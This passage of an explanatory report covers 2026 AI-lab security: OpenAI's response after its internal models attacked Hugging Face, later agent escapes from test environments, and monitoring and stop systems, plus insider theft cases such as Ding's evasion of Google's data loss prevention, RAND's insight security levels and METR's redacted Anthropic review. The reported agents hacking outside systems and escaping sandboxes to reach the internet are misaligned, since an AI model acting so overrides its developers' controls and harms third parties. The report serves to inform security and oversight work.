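OpenAI first locked down the weights of the internal model family behind the attack, which it reported having done by July 23. On July 29, it found and shut down another checkpoint (a saved copy of a model's weights) from the same family. RAND had warned about overlooked copies like this one. OpenAI also moved the family's checkpoints to restricted storage, removed the copies it found in their original locations and began changing the encryption keys.

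In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on August 7, OpenAI said it was introducing "enhanced model weight protections and encryption" for its more capable models. On August 26, it said it was "further controlling access to model weights", citing the July incident and the capabilities of Astra, its next major model.

OpenAI's *Safety overview*, published with GPT-6 Astra in September, lists checkpoint encryption among the steps the company had taken to protect Astra and similar models. Encryption does not stop an employee who has permission to decrypt the weights. The promise about access is harder to judge because neither August announcement gave the number of people with access or a target for reducing it.

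OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and the August 26 technical report describe most of the other changes. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) covers what the company reported on November 18.

| Promise | Status in August | Status in November |
|---|---|---|
| Keep risky research away from the internet | In place for some work, with other work on hold | OpenAI trains models without live internet access |
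| Monitor models' reasoning and actions | Required when the more capable models use tools in training or tests | Covers all internal uses that involve tools |
| Stop dangerous work quickly | Tools in development | A system called Control Room can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction |
| Use AI to test the barriers | Initial tests under way | Teams of models try to escape or reach the internet |
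| Set clearer rules for responding to warnings | In development | Employees can flag safety incidents for possible public disclosure |

The last promise, which OpenAI made in August, was to define which warnings staff must escalate, which teams must respond and who can stop a test. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, gave early guidelines for investigating incidents in which models misbehave. The November report shows a new way to raise incidents for disclosure, but not a finished set of rules for responding to warnings.

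All these reports of progress come from OpenAI itself. On August 28, it restarted a large training run that it had held back until the new safety and security requirements were in place, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Less than a month later, its monitors detected a research model exploiting a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1. The barriers had failed again, but the monitoring worked, and OpenAI stopped the work, which it had not done after the alert on June 27.

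OpenAI has also looked for weaknesses itself. Its *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published in October, reported that AI agents attacking the company's new defences had escaped from hardened virtual machines and found new routes to the internet. OpenAI does not claim that its test environments are impossible to breach.

### Why the second disclosure came sooner

The simplest explanation for OpenAI's quick disclosure in July 2026 is that Hugging Face had already published. Hugging Face had hired forensic specialists, alerted law enforcement and collected evidence that contained the name of an OpenAI server. If OpenAI had stayed silent, Hugging Face could have announced the connection itself, and OpenAI would have appeared to be hiding it. The 2023 incident had no known outside victim who could force OpenAI to disclose it.

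OpenAI's reasons for silence in 2023 would also have justified keeping part of the 2026 incident private. When the agents broke into OpenAI's own systems, they did not affect its customer data, and no foreign government was involved. OpenAI still disclosed that breach, first at Black Hat and then in more detail in its technical report, but by then Hugging Face and others in the industry were demanding a full account.

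The compromise that responders found on July 5 is a closer parallel to the 2023 incident, because OpenAI then knew of a serious breach but not of any outside victim. It told JFrog about the flaw the next day, but the public did not learn of the compromise until later. This does not prove that OpenAI would have kept it secret, because Hugging Face published only 11 days after the discovery, when OpenAI might still have been investigating.

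Other disclosures in 2026 are some evidence that OpenAI's habits had changed. In May, it announced that attackers had reached its systems through TanStack, a supplier of open-source software. But Digital Watch's *OpenAI responds to TanStack supply chain cyber attack* reports that users of OpenAI's Mac apps had to install updates before June 12, so the company could hardly have kept quiet. On July 20, OpenAI reported pausing access to another internal model that had got around its controls. This is better evidence of a change, because apparently no outside victim had forced the announcement.

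OpenAI also seems to have disclosed more in the August report than it had to. It volunteered that it had missed warnings and that its training may have rewarded some of the behaviour behind the attack, neither of which Hugging Face could have known. But state investigators might eventually have uncovered both. Alabama's attorney general had sent the company a subpoena that week, and other states had asked it to preserve documents.

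Anthropic and Meta made similar disclosures after OpenAI's, saying that their models had hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios. An outside testing company had set up Meta's test incorrectly, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office. These disclosures may point to a new industry norm, but both cases involved outside systems, so they do not show what a company would do about a purely internal failure.

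Later events are also evidence against a firm new norm at OpenAI. In September, the company confirmed another incident involving its agents only after Reuters had reported it. In November, California sued OpenAI, alleging that its agents had escaped from testing environments in at least 80 incidents.

OpenAI had nothing to gain from publicising the theft from its staff forum. The attack on Hugging Face was embarrassing, but it showed how capable OpenAI's models were, and the company's first statement described their "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities". OpenAI may therefore be more willing to discuss dangerous behaviour by its models than an ordinary theft of its research.

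The July statement's timing is better explained by the existence of an outside victim than by a new norm of disclosure. The detail in the August report is harder to explain that way, and probably reflects some change in how OpenAI reports failures involving its models. Its November policy lets employees propose disclosure, which could help if another internal intrusion occurs. But when employees and managers disagree, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of the company's own safety leaders, decides.

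## Insider cases at Google, xAI and OpenAI

Employees need confidential material to do their jobs, so a developer cannot lock them out as it would a hacker. RAND does not expect a company below SL3 to withstand insiders, and Anthropic's ASL-3 standard does not cover some of them. When a company's own controls fail, it can turn to the courts. A jury has convicted a former Google engineer of stealing trade secrets. xAI has sued a former engineer and, separately, OpenAI. US prosecutors have accused an OpenAI engineer of hiding a recording device in a meeting room.

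### How Linwei Ding copied Google's files

Google hired Linwei Ding as a software engineer in 2019. He worked on software that helps GPUs, the chips many companies use to train AI models, run efficiently in Google's supercomputing data centres. The job gave him access to confidential documents about those centres. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he uploaded such documents to a personal Google Cloud account from May 21, 2022, until the following spring.

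Ding copied the contents of the files into the Apple Notes app on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded those instead of the originals. Prosecutors alleged that this method evaded Google's data loss prevention software, which monitors transfers out of a company's network, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing In California Arrested For Theft*. Such software often recognises a protected file by its name, label or origin, and a PDF made from personal notes may keep none of these.

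Ding transferred 1,255 documents with an estimated 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. Prosecutors treated 105 of them as trade secrets, Bloomberg Government reported in *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). Those 105 probably account for the "more than two thousand pages" mentioned in the U.S. Department of Justice's verdict announcement, *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*.

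The trade secrets described Google's own AI chips (TPUs), its GPU systems, a custom network card, and the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer. They did not include model weights, and most resemble algorithmic insights. The prosecution's expert witnesses said the documents would let Ding skip much of a design process that had taken Google more than ten years, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026).

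Less than a month after the first upload, the head of Rongshu, a young Chinese technology company, offered Ding the job of chief technology officer for about $14,800 a month, plus a bonus and stock. Ding spent the five months from late October 2022 in China, where he helped Rongshu seek investment. By May 2023, he had founded his own company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, to build software for managing large clusters of AI chips. MiraclePlus, a Chinese start-up programme, invested in Zhisuan through an affiliate for a 7% stake. A Zhisuan document mentioned experience with Google's computing platform and added that "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". Ding did not tell Google about either company.

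### How Google found out

Google first caught Ding through a later, smaller upload, which he made to a second personal account on December 2, 2023, while in China. On December 8, he told a company investigator that he wanted evidence of his own work and had no intention of leaving the company. He also signed a statement that he had deleted all Google material in his possession. He did not mention the earlier uploads, and Google apparently did not yet search for them.

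After signing the statement, Ding downloaded the stolen trade secrets from his cloud account to his own computer. He booked a one-way flight to Beijing for January 7, 2024, and resigned on December 26, 2023.

Three days later, Google learned that Ding had presented Zhisuan to investors in Beijing as its chief executive. It suspended his network access, locked his laptop and searched his past activity. The search uncovered the uploads of 2022 and 2023, more than 19 months after the first one. Camera footage also showed another employee scanning Ding's badge at a Google building on three days in December when Ding was in China. Bloomberg Government identifies that employee as one of Ding's former interns.

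Google had logged Ding's transfers as they happened, so it could reconstruct them once it had a reason to look, but the logs did not lead to an alert. Even after Google caught Ding with one set of files, it did not run a full search until three weeks later, when news of an investor event prompted one.

The false badge scans also expose a weakness in how Google checked its employees' locations. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, Google's security team received an alert if someone entered a building in one place while using the network from another. Google also automatically limited network access for employees travelling to China. If Ding was using the network from China on the days his badge was scanned, the scans should have triggered an alert. Prosecutors do not say in the indictment whether they did, and Google discovered the false scans by watching the footage.

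Google acted quickly after December 29. The FBI searched Ding's home on January 6, the day before his flight. OpenAI, by contrast, had not told any law enforcement agency about the 2023 theft from its staff forum.

### The trade secret defence

Under US law, a trade secret is information that has economic value because others do not know it and that its owner takes reasonable measures to keep secret. Ding's lawyers argued that Google had not taken such measures. They said that more than 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of the 105 documents, and that some of the documents had no confidentiality notice. Google had already published some of the information in patents. His lawyers also argued that Ding had never used the documents, passed them on or tried to sell them.

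Prosecutors pointed to Google's guards, badges, login checks, staff training and confidentiality agreements. They said in the indictment that Google restricted the trade secrets to employees whose work related to them, which is hard to reconcile with the defence's figure of 160,000. They also argued that Ding uploaded more documents when potential investors asked for more technical detail. The jury deliberated for three hours and convicted him on all 14 counts on January 29, 2026. Judge Vince Chhabria upheld the theft convictions in June.

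The verdict is weak evidence that Google's controls were good. A company can take measures that a jury considers reasonable and still leave important documents open to far more people than need them. Stricter compartmentalisation might have kept some of the TPU designs from Ding, whose work was mainly on GPU software. It would not have protected everything he took, because he needed some of it for his job.

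### Why theft was easier to prove than espionage

Prosecutors charged Ding twice for each of the seven categories of trade secret, once with theft and once with economic espionage. Both charges require a stolen trade secret, but they differ mainly in what the thief must have intended or known.

| | Trade secret theft | Economic espionage |
|---|---|---|
| Who the thief must mean to benefit | Anyone other than the owner | A foreign government, or a body or agent of one (knowing that it will benefit is enough) |
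| Must the thief intend or know of harm to the owner? | Yes | No |
| Maximum penalty per count | 10 years and $250,000 | 15 years and $5 million |
| Outcome for Ding | Seven convictions stand | Judge acquitted him on all seven counts |

Before the trial, Ding had asked Judge Chhabria to drop the espionage charges, arguing that no foreign government had sponsored or coordinated the theft. Chhabria refused because the law does not require this, Courthouse News reported. Prosecutors only had to prove that Ding intended or knew that the theft would benefit the Chinese government or one of its bodies.

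The prosecutors' evidence of Ding's intent dated from months after the uploads they had charged as theft, which ended in April 2023. In November 2023, Ding cited Chinese national AI policy in a presentation for investors. Late that year, he applied to a government-sponsored talent programme in Shanghai, writing that his product would help China match international computing power. A Zhisuan memo from December discussed selling services to government agencies. At a hearing in June 2026, Chhabria said it was very hard to infer Ding's intent in April from what he did in September or October.

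Prosecutors responded that Ding could have planned to work with the Chinese government as early as May 2022. They also argued that when he moved the files to his own computer in December 2023, this was part of the same crime. Chhabria replied that the theft had been complete by April 2023. He doubted that prosecutors had ever presented the December download to the jury as a theft, and they had dated every count in the indictment between June 2022 and April 2023.

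On August 20, Chhabria acquitted Ding of economic espionage for lack of evidence that he intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. The lawyers Adams and Brown conclude in *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage* (2026) that a defendant's ineptitude can weaken the proof of intent to help a foreign state.

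Chhabria had no similar doubt about private gain, and found "overwhelming evidence" in the June order that Ding meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan during the uploads, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026). That was enough for theft, because the offense does not depend on which outsider benefits.

The acquittal may not help many future defendants. Someone who applied to a government programme before copying the files would leave much better evidence of intent. Ding's lawyer, Grant Fondo, told the court that prosecutors could have filled the gap with a few sentences at trial. The Justice Department has appealed, so a higher court may restore the convictions.

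### The sentence and the sanctions

On September 1, 2026, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. Ding must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine, according to *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026), but Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) gives the fine as $25,000. The restitution equals about 13 months of the salary Rongshu had offered him. Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

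On October 19, the US State Department then imposed sanctions on Zhisuan and four entities in the MiraclePlus network, including two of its venture capital funds, according to IANS's *US sanctions five Chinese firms over AI theft* (2026). Rongshu was not among those sanctioned. The department used the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022, which authorises sanctions on foreign people and organisations involved in significant theft of US trade secrets.

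Mr. Sanctions' *October 19, 2026* (2026) reproduces the entry for one of the funds. The sanctions block all the fund's property within US reach, prohibit transactions with it other than importing goods, and restrict loans from US banks.

Sanctions do not require a jury verdict. The State Department said that Zhisuan had "knowingly engaged in, or benefitted from" significant theft, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). At Ding's trial, prosecutors had offered no evidence that he forwarded the secrets to anyone, The Wire China reported. Zhisuan could still have benefited, since Ding ran the company and used his knowledge of Google's systems to promote it. But the public evidence that it benefited is weaker than the evidence against Ding.

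China's commerce ministry expressed "firm opposition" and promised unspecified measures in response. It said the country's AI achievements had nothing to do with stolen secrets.

### xAI's two lawsuits

xAI, the AI company founded by Elon Musk, sued its former engineer Xuechen Li in August 2025. In its complaint, it alleged that Li had copied confidential files from his work laptop to storage he controlled, and that he had accepted a job at OpenAI. In early September, a federal court temporarily barred him from working on generative AI for OpenAI or another competitor. This is a civil case, so xAI has to show only that its claims are more likely true than not, and it can win money and court orders but cannot send anyone to prison.

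Later that month, xAI separately sued OpenAI, accusing it of hiring xAI employees to obtain xAI's secrets. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit on February 24, 2026, because xAI had described its former employees' conduct but no misconduct by OpenAI itself. xAI revised the suit, and Lin dismissed it again on June 15, reasoning that the contacts xAI described were consistent with ordinary job interviews. OpenAI said that Li had never worked there.

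A dismissal at this stage means the accusations, even if true, would not amount to a valid claim. Lin therefore did not decide whether Li had taken anything, which is a matter for the other suit. OpenAI's statement about Li makes it less likely that OpenAI used xAI's secrets, but does not rule it out, because a candidate can reveal a secret before starting a job.

The former employer can examine its own laptops and logs, but the best evidence of what a competitor asked for or received is usually in the competitor's messages. A court normally orders the competitor to hand over those messages only if the former employer's suit survives an early challenge.

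A lower bar would also have drawbacks. Interviewers routinely ask candidates about their past work, and if such questions were enough for a lawsuit, AI researchers could hardly change jobs. California, where many of them work, refuses to enforce most agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. Trade secret law is therefore one of a developer's few legal tools when a researcher leaves, but it does not cover the researcher's general skill and experience.

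If xAI's account is right, its laptop controls failed to stop Li from copying confidential files to outside storage. xAI's detection worked better than Google's, because the company identified the alleged copying within weeks. It obtained a court order soon afterwards.

### The recording device at OpenAI

Around September 30, 2026, a recording device was found in a meeting room used by OpenAI's executives. An engineer from the company's product team was arrested on October 9 and charged with hiding it. TechSpot reported in October 2026 that OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed model weights.

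A judge ordered the former OpenAI engineer to stay in custody after prosecutors argued that the engineer had "considerable resources and ties to Saudi Arabia", according to Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Must Stay In Custody In Recording Case*. Prosecutors often make such arguments to show that a defendant might flee, and these ties are not evidence that a foreign government was involved. The Chinese news site Ifeng reported in November 2026 that the engineer had pleaded not guilty, and the accusation remains unproven.

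If the allegation is true, physical security failed. An employee with ordinary access to the building could bring in a recorder and leave it where executives talked. Egress limits and file permissions can't prevent this. The recorder was still discovered, and the investigation identified a suspect in about nine days.

The lack of access to weights is only partly reassuring, because a recorder in a meeting room would be a poor way to obtain them. It would be more likely to capture executives discussing unreleased products, research results, business deals and security problems. The harm would depend on how long the device had been recording and whether anyone had collected the audio.

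### What courts can deter

Trade secret law works best against someone who copies documents, stays within reach of the court and has a career to lose. Ding had a one-way ticket to China, which has no extradition treaty with the United States, for the day after the FBI search. If Google had learned of the investor event ten days later, he might have been beyond the reach of a US court. The threat of an American prison may also do little to deter an agent whom a foreign state has promised to protect.

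The length of Ding's sentence will probably matter less to the next insider than the chance of being caught. Criminologists generally find that certainty of punishment deters crime more than severity. An engineer who reads about the case learns that a thief may serve less than a year and that Google missed the copying for 19 months. Google can do more about slow detection than about short sentences, by searching an employee's full transfer history as soon as it finds one suspicious upload.

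Courts are also poor at protecting ideas that people remember. Ding left more than a thousand files in an account that the FBI could search, but a researcher who memorises a training technique and explains it to a new employer may leave no evidence. The xAI rulings show that a former employer can do little in court without direct evidence that its competitor sought or used a secret.

Legal action can also come too late. The jury convicted Ding more than three and a half years after his first upload, and by then competitors might have discovered some AI techniques themselves. A company can get a temporary order like the one against Li much faster, but only once it knows whom to suspect.

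Sanctions can reach investors and companies abroad, and might lead a start-up programme to check where a founder's technology came from. They would have less effect on a company that doesn't need American customers or finance.

The requirement to take reasonable measures could also encourage developers to tighten security, since a company that neglects it risks losing its legal protection. The Ding case gives them little incentive to do so, because Google's secrets still qualified even though his lawyers told the jury that more than 160,000 people could open many of the documents.

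## Keeping research methods secret

Courts can do little about a method that a researcher carries away in memory, so a developer has to control who learns it. In July 2026, RAND published the first systematic guide to doing so, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' study of algorithmic insights. They describe five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, and match each to the attacker class of the same number, as RAND had done for weights. They set out what a company would probably need to do to keep a chosen method from a chosen class of attacker, but they do not say which methods it should keep secret.

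### How RAND built the levels

The researchers held a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025. Ten experts attended, and ten more took part remotely in their own time. The researchers also interviewed eight experts at length. The experts judged, yes or no, whether each attack was feasible and whether a defence could stop it, and the researchers combined these judgements into five-point scores. Comparing the attack and defence scores showed where a draft level was too weak or stronger than it needed to be.

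Most of the panel worked in security. RAND lists four security engineers, four security leaders and three specialists in spying through people, but one participant with expertise in AI research. The panel was therefore well suited to finding attacks but less suited to judging how much the defences would slow research down.

The 44 attack vectors fall into the same nine groups as the ones for weights, from ordinary hacking to physical intrusion and attacks through suppliers. Thirty-eight come from the earlier study. The six new ones are:

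- drawing secrets out of employees in innocent-seeming conversation
- learning them from former employees
- watching or listening from outside the building
- planting cameras or microphones inside it
- reading a screen over someone's shoulder
- poisoning a model's training data so that the model later copies secrets to a less secure place.

The first five would be nearly useless for obtaining a terabyte of weights, but they work for a method that someone can explain in a few sentences. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a 2016 experiment at 46 companies in which hired testers tried to obtain sensitive information just by looking. They succeeded in 91% of attempts, and about half of the attempts took less than 15 minutes.

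AI tools can also leak methods. A coding assistant that can search all of a company's code may suggest lines from a secret project to an employee who has no access to it. Even so, the experts worried most about people, including employees who give secrets away without realising it.

### The five levels

The levels are cumulative, and each builds on the matching level for weights. A company can still aim for different levels, such as SL4 for its weights and ISL2 for its methods, if it thinks attackers are more likely to target the weights.

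To show how the levels differ, RAND imagines a company whose training team has found a recipe that greatly reduces the computing power a model needs. A researcher on the data team wants to know how well the recipe works with different kinds of training data. With no controls, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read, and the researcher downloads it to her laptop.

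| Level | Example measures | What the data researcher gets |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Software that detects attacks on laptops; confidentiality agreements that cover research methods | The full recipe, which any employee can open |
| ISL2 | Encrypted disks; sharing only with teams that need the work; exit procedures for leavers | A summary, if the training team's leader agrees |
| ISL3 | Codenames for projects; no personal devices or USB drives; background checks | A summary without the techniques, sent through a channel that logs it and alerts security to a first-time transfer |
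| ISL4 | Isolated networks; separate encryption keys for each project; soundproof rooms | A similar summary, which two people must approve and which carries a mark identifying her copy |
| ISL5 | Separate shielded buildings; security clearances; no remote work | A summary on a physical device that two people hand over, from colleagues whose names she does not know |

RAND thinks many developers already have the measures in ISL1 and ISL2. Defence contractors and other regulated companies work with restrictions like those in ISL3. Reaching the two highest levels would change how a research company operates, and might require government help.

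### Why compartmentalisation comes first

A developer can keep weights on a few servers, but it has to share a method with the people who use it. RAND therefore organises the whole scale around compartmentalisation, which reduces both the number of people who know any of a method and the number who know all of it.

The more people know a method, the more likely it is to leak. Suppose each of them has an independent 1% chance of leaking it in a given year. If *n* people know it, the chance of at least one leak that year is 1 − 0.99^*n*, which is about 5% for five people, 40% for 50 and more than 99% for 500.

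Splitting the method among teams also makes it less likely that all of it leaks. If the 50 people work in five teams of ten, and each team knows a fifth of the method, the chance that something leaks is still about 40%. But the chance that all five parts leak in the same year is less than 1 in 100,000. This assumes that leaks are independent, which real leaks are not, and a state that badly wanted the method would target all five teams. At ISL5, it would need a separate operation against each one.

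Some of the most valuable ideas are hard to split among teams. A company can divide a recipe with hundreds of settings, but the transformer's attention mechanism is a single idea that fits on a page. The company can only protect an idea like that by limiting how many people hear it. Researchers also often make progress by combining ideas from several areas, so someone usually has to know more than one part.

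### From whiteboard to production

The imaginary recipe could leak at every stage of its development.

- **Whiteboard:** two researchers sketch the idea in a meeting room. A visitor could read the board, someone could photograph it through the window, or a hidden recorder could pick up the discussion. At ISL3, the company blocks the view from outside and staff may not leave notes on the board. At ISL4, the most sensitive conversations move to soundproof rooms.
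- **First experiments:** the idea becomes code on laptops and servers. A thief could take a laptop, or a malicious open-source package could copy the code. ISL2 requires encrypted disks, ISL3 requires staff to vet outside software, and ISL4 bans coding assistants that send code to another company.
- **Write-up:** the recipe spreads to design documents, chat messages and slides for executives, where one wrong sharing setting could expose it. ISL3 adds sensitivity labels and watermarks. At ISL4, the company can plant slightly different versions with different people, so that a leaked copy points to its source.
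- **Full training run:** engineers, and perhaps a cloud provider, handle configuration files and logs that reveal the settings. At ISL3, software assembles the complete recipe only when the job runs and then removes access to it.
- **Release:** customers may work out part of the method from the model's answers or speed, and an employee may describe it in a talk. ISL2 keeps revealing details out of error messages, and ISL4 requires a review of papers and posts that touch on sensitive work.
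- **Departure:** the inventors leave for other jobs. The company can recover their laptops and remind them of their agreements, but they still know the recipe.

The fewest people know about a research method when it is first sketched on a whiteboard, but it may also have the least protection then, because nobody yet knows whether it works. A company is unlikely to assign a codename to an idea that will probably fail. By the time the results justify one, the idea may already be in photographs, old chats and abandoned code. Failed methods deserve some protection too, since a competitor can save money by learning what not to try.

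### What the highest levels would cost researchers

At ISL4, researchers would need approval for international travel. They could work remotely only from a few approved locations, not from hotels or conferences. Security staff would search them as they left secure areas. Researchers with the most sensitive access would have to report relationships that could expose them to pressure. The company would combine door records, travel records and the content of messages to look for unusual behaviour.

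Under ISL5, researchers could not work remotely on sensitive methods and could discuss them only in approved rooms. The company could forbid some trips and might require staff to live on or beside the site. The company would also limit access to people cleared by a single country, such as cleared US persons. At an American company, that would shut out many foreign researchers regardless of their individual records.

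RAND's experts disagreed about whether shielded buildings and soundproofing were worthwhile. Most of those with intelligence backgrounds considered them essential against states, while some from traditional cybersecurity doubted that they were necessary or good value. Supporters of strict security didn't deny that it would be expensive for research, and the sceptics generally didn't deny the need for it.

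Brass-Gershovich and colleagues do not estimate how much the measures would slow research, which is the figure a company would most need when deciding whether to adopt them. Some measures could also backfire. A researcher who cannot travel, publish or talk to peers has more reason to leave, and would take knowledge of the method with them. The altered recipes that help to trace a leak could also lead an honest colleague to waste an experiment.

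A company can't wait until the need is obvious, because secure buildings and clearance programmes can take years to set up.

### What developers do in practice

OpenAI had begun to adopt such measures by 2024. In July 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that it had restricted sensitive projects to approved groups, which staff called tents. During work on what became the o1 model, released in September 2024, employees had to check that a colleague was in the tent before discussing it in shared office space. OpenAI also blocked unapproved internet connections and installed fingerprint scanners on some doors. It sped up these changes after DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released a competing model in January 2025.

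Fingerprint scanners first appear on RAND's scale at ISL4, and the tents resemble the formal compartments of ISL3. Yet the shared code repository that former insiders described in 2026 would fall short of ISL2. OpenAI disputes their account, but if it is right, the company had added some advanced protections before finishing the basic ones.

Some measures adopted for other reasons now also help keep research secret. OpenAI began training models without live internet access after its agents escaped from their tests in 2026, and this also removes one route an intruder could use to send research out.

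Google DeepMind has focused on restricting what its researchers publish. In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that the company had introduced a six-month delay for strategically valuable papers on generative AI, and that researchers often had to persuade several colleagues before publishing. Google researchers had published the transformer architecture in 2017, and competitors built their own models on it.

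Six months is a substantial delay in this field. RAND cites a historical rate at which the computing power needed for a given result halves about every eight months. At that rate, six months of progress cuts the requirement by about 40%, though a single paper would account for only a small part of that. The delay also doesn't stop researchers from moving to a competitor in the meantime and taking their knowledge with them.

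A company that reviews papers for trade secrets can also use that review to block embarrassing ones. According to the same newspaper, current and former staff said that DeepMind had held back a paper that compared Google's Gemini model unfavourably with OpenAI's GPT-4.

### Confidentiality agreements and whistleblowers

Contracts back up these controls. At ISL1, RAND recommends confidentiality agreements that specifically cover research methods, and at ISL3 it recommends a separate agreement for each compartment. These agreements make the duty of confidentiality clear, though they can't stop anyone from talking, and they help to show a court that the company took reasonable measures to protect its secrets, as prosecutors argued in the Ding case.

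A non-disparagement agreement goes further by forbidding criticism even when it reveals no secret. In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and that those who refused could lose equity they had already earned. OpenAI apologised and said it had never taken back anyone's equity. It dropped the clause from its exit papers and released people who had already left from it, except where the promise bound both sides. Former employees' confidentiality obligations remained.

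In July 2024, the *Washington Post* reported that whistleblowers had complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission about OpenAI's agreements with its employees. The whistleblowers said the agreements required employees to get the company's consent before giving information to federal regulators. OpenAI replied that its policies protected employees' right to make such disclosures.

US law now limits what these contracts can do. Since 2016, people have been allowed to reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of the law. This is little help to an employee who thinks a project is dangerous but legal, though a California law that took effect in January 2026 protects some employees who report catastrophic risks to the authorities or to certain people inside the company.

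Neither law clearly protects someone who gives information to a private organisation. The three OpenAI researchers who lost their jobs in October 2026 had allegedly done so with an outside AI safety group, so the laws might not have protected them even if their concerns were justified.

RAND includes whistleblower protection among its measures at ISL2 for security reasons, since staff may be the first to notice a colleague's misconduct. A reporting channel that employees trust may also make them less likely to leak. But strict compartmentalisation makes whistleblowing harder, because an employee who sees only one part of a project may never learn enough to recognise a danger.

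### METR's redacted assessment of Anthropic

Outsiders face the same difficulty as that employee. Anthropic's solution is to let selected evaluators see information it will not publish. In October 2026, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that METR staff were receiving "employee-like access". It explained that some information relevant to its safety work could help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training.

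METR used its access to study how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The study took more than eleven weeks and the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR held about 15 interviews with employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. It accepted free use of Anthropic's models but no payment.

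METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It said a multiple closer to 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising. Its best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could state its main conclusions freely. It also had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made cuts and whether its findings depended on the removed material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some cuts were hard to describe without revealing the information that had been removed.

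The missing evidence matters more because much of it had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to put it together. Estimates based on the published test scores also vary. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's main analysis of the scores gave an acceleration of 1.9 times, but other ways of doing the analysis gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. Someone who doubts the 1.9 figure can't check whether the hidden evidence supports it.

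The private version of Anthropic's August risk report had already given a different impression from the public one. The public version put the speed-up of Anthropic's research below a factor of two, according to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. In the private version, the central estimate was only just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

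That difference affected the assessment of risk. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information that could accelerate other developers. This is plausible, because evidence about how AI speeds up research can itself be an algorithmic insight. A competitor that learned which tasks Anthropic had successfully automated would know where to focus its own effort. If faster progress is dangerous, withholding that evidence from competitors makes everyone a little safer. Withholding it also protects Anthropic's business, and outsiders cannot tell which motive led to a particular redaction.

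Liam Byrne, chair of the British House of Commons business committee, asked Anthropic for the full text on November 27. The company's head for the UK and Ireland refused in a letter on December 4. In it, White (2026) called the information "highly commercially sensitive" and accepted that withholding it made METR's work hard for others to verify.

The same day, Byrne (2026) replied that arguments against publishing the text did not rule out showing it to a parliamentary committee in confidence. He asked for a confidential copy by December 11, and wrote that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies were putting competition ahead of public safety. His distinction is sound, because Anthropic had already shown the evidence to METR without publishing it. Anthropic therefore needs another reason to refuse the committee.

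One possible reason is that each additional reader is another potential source of leaks. Attackers also target evaluators. METR (2026) disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models in March and had tried to reach its internal data in May. It believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near-misses and spent more on security. A committee could reduce the risk by reading the document at Anthropic's offices and keeping no copy.

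Before METR published its assessment, Cotra (2026) argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the science of losing control of AI is too young for auditing in the usual sense, because researchers have no settled methods for measuring the risk and companies do not make standard claims that an auditor could verify. A financial auditor can keep a client's books private because accountants broadly agree on how to read them. METR had to rely on judgement, and confidential access would not give other researchers the evidence they need to improve on that judgement or learn from its mistakes.

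Counting redactions also understates how much companies withhold. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, an earlier Anthropic risk report, from February 2026, had no specific redactions for METR to comment on, but it relied heavily on internal tests, monitoring and a staff survey that Anthropic summarised without publishing. METR did not assess whether leaving out that evidence was appropriate.

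Anthropic could partly answer the objection by releasing the evidence later. Because many insights lose their value with time, much of what it removed in November 2026 may not need permanent protection. White wrote that the company was still assessing the trade-off, but gave no date for publishing any of the removed material.

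## Four exposures at Anthropic in 2026

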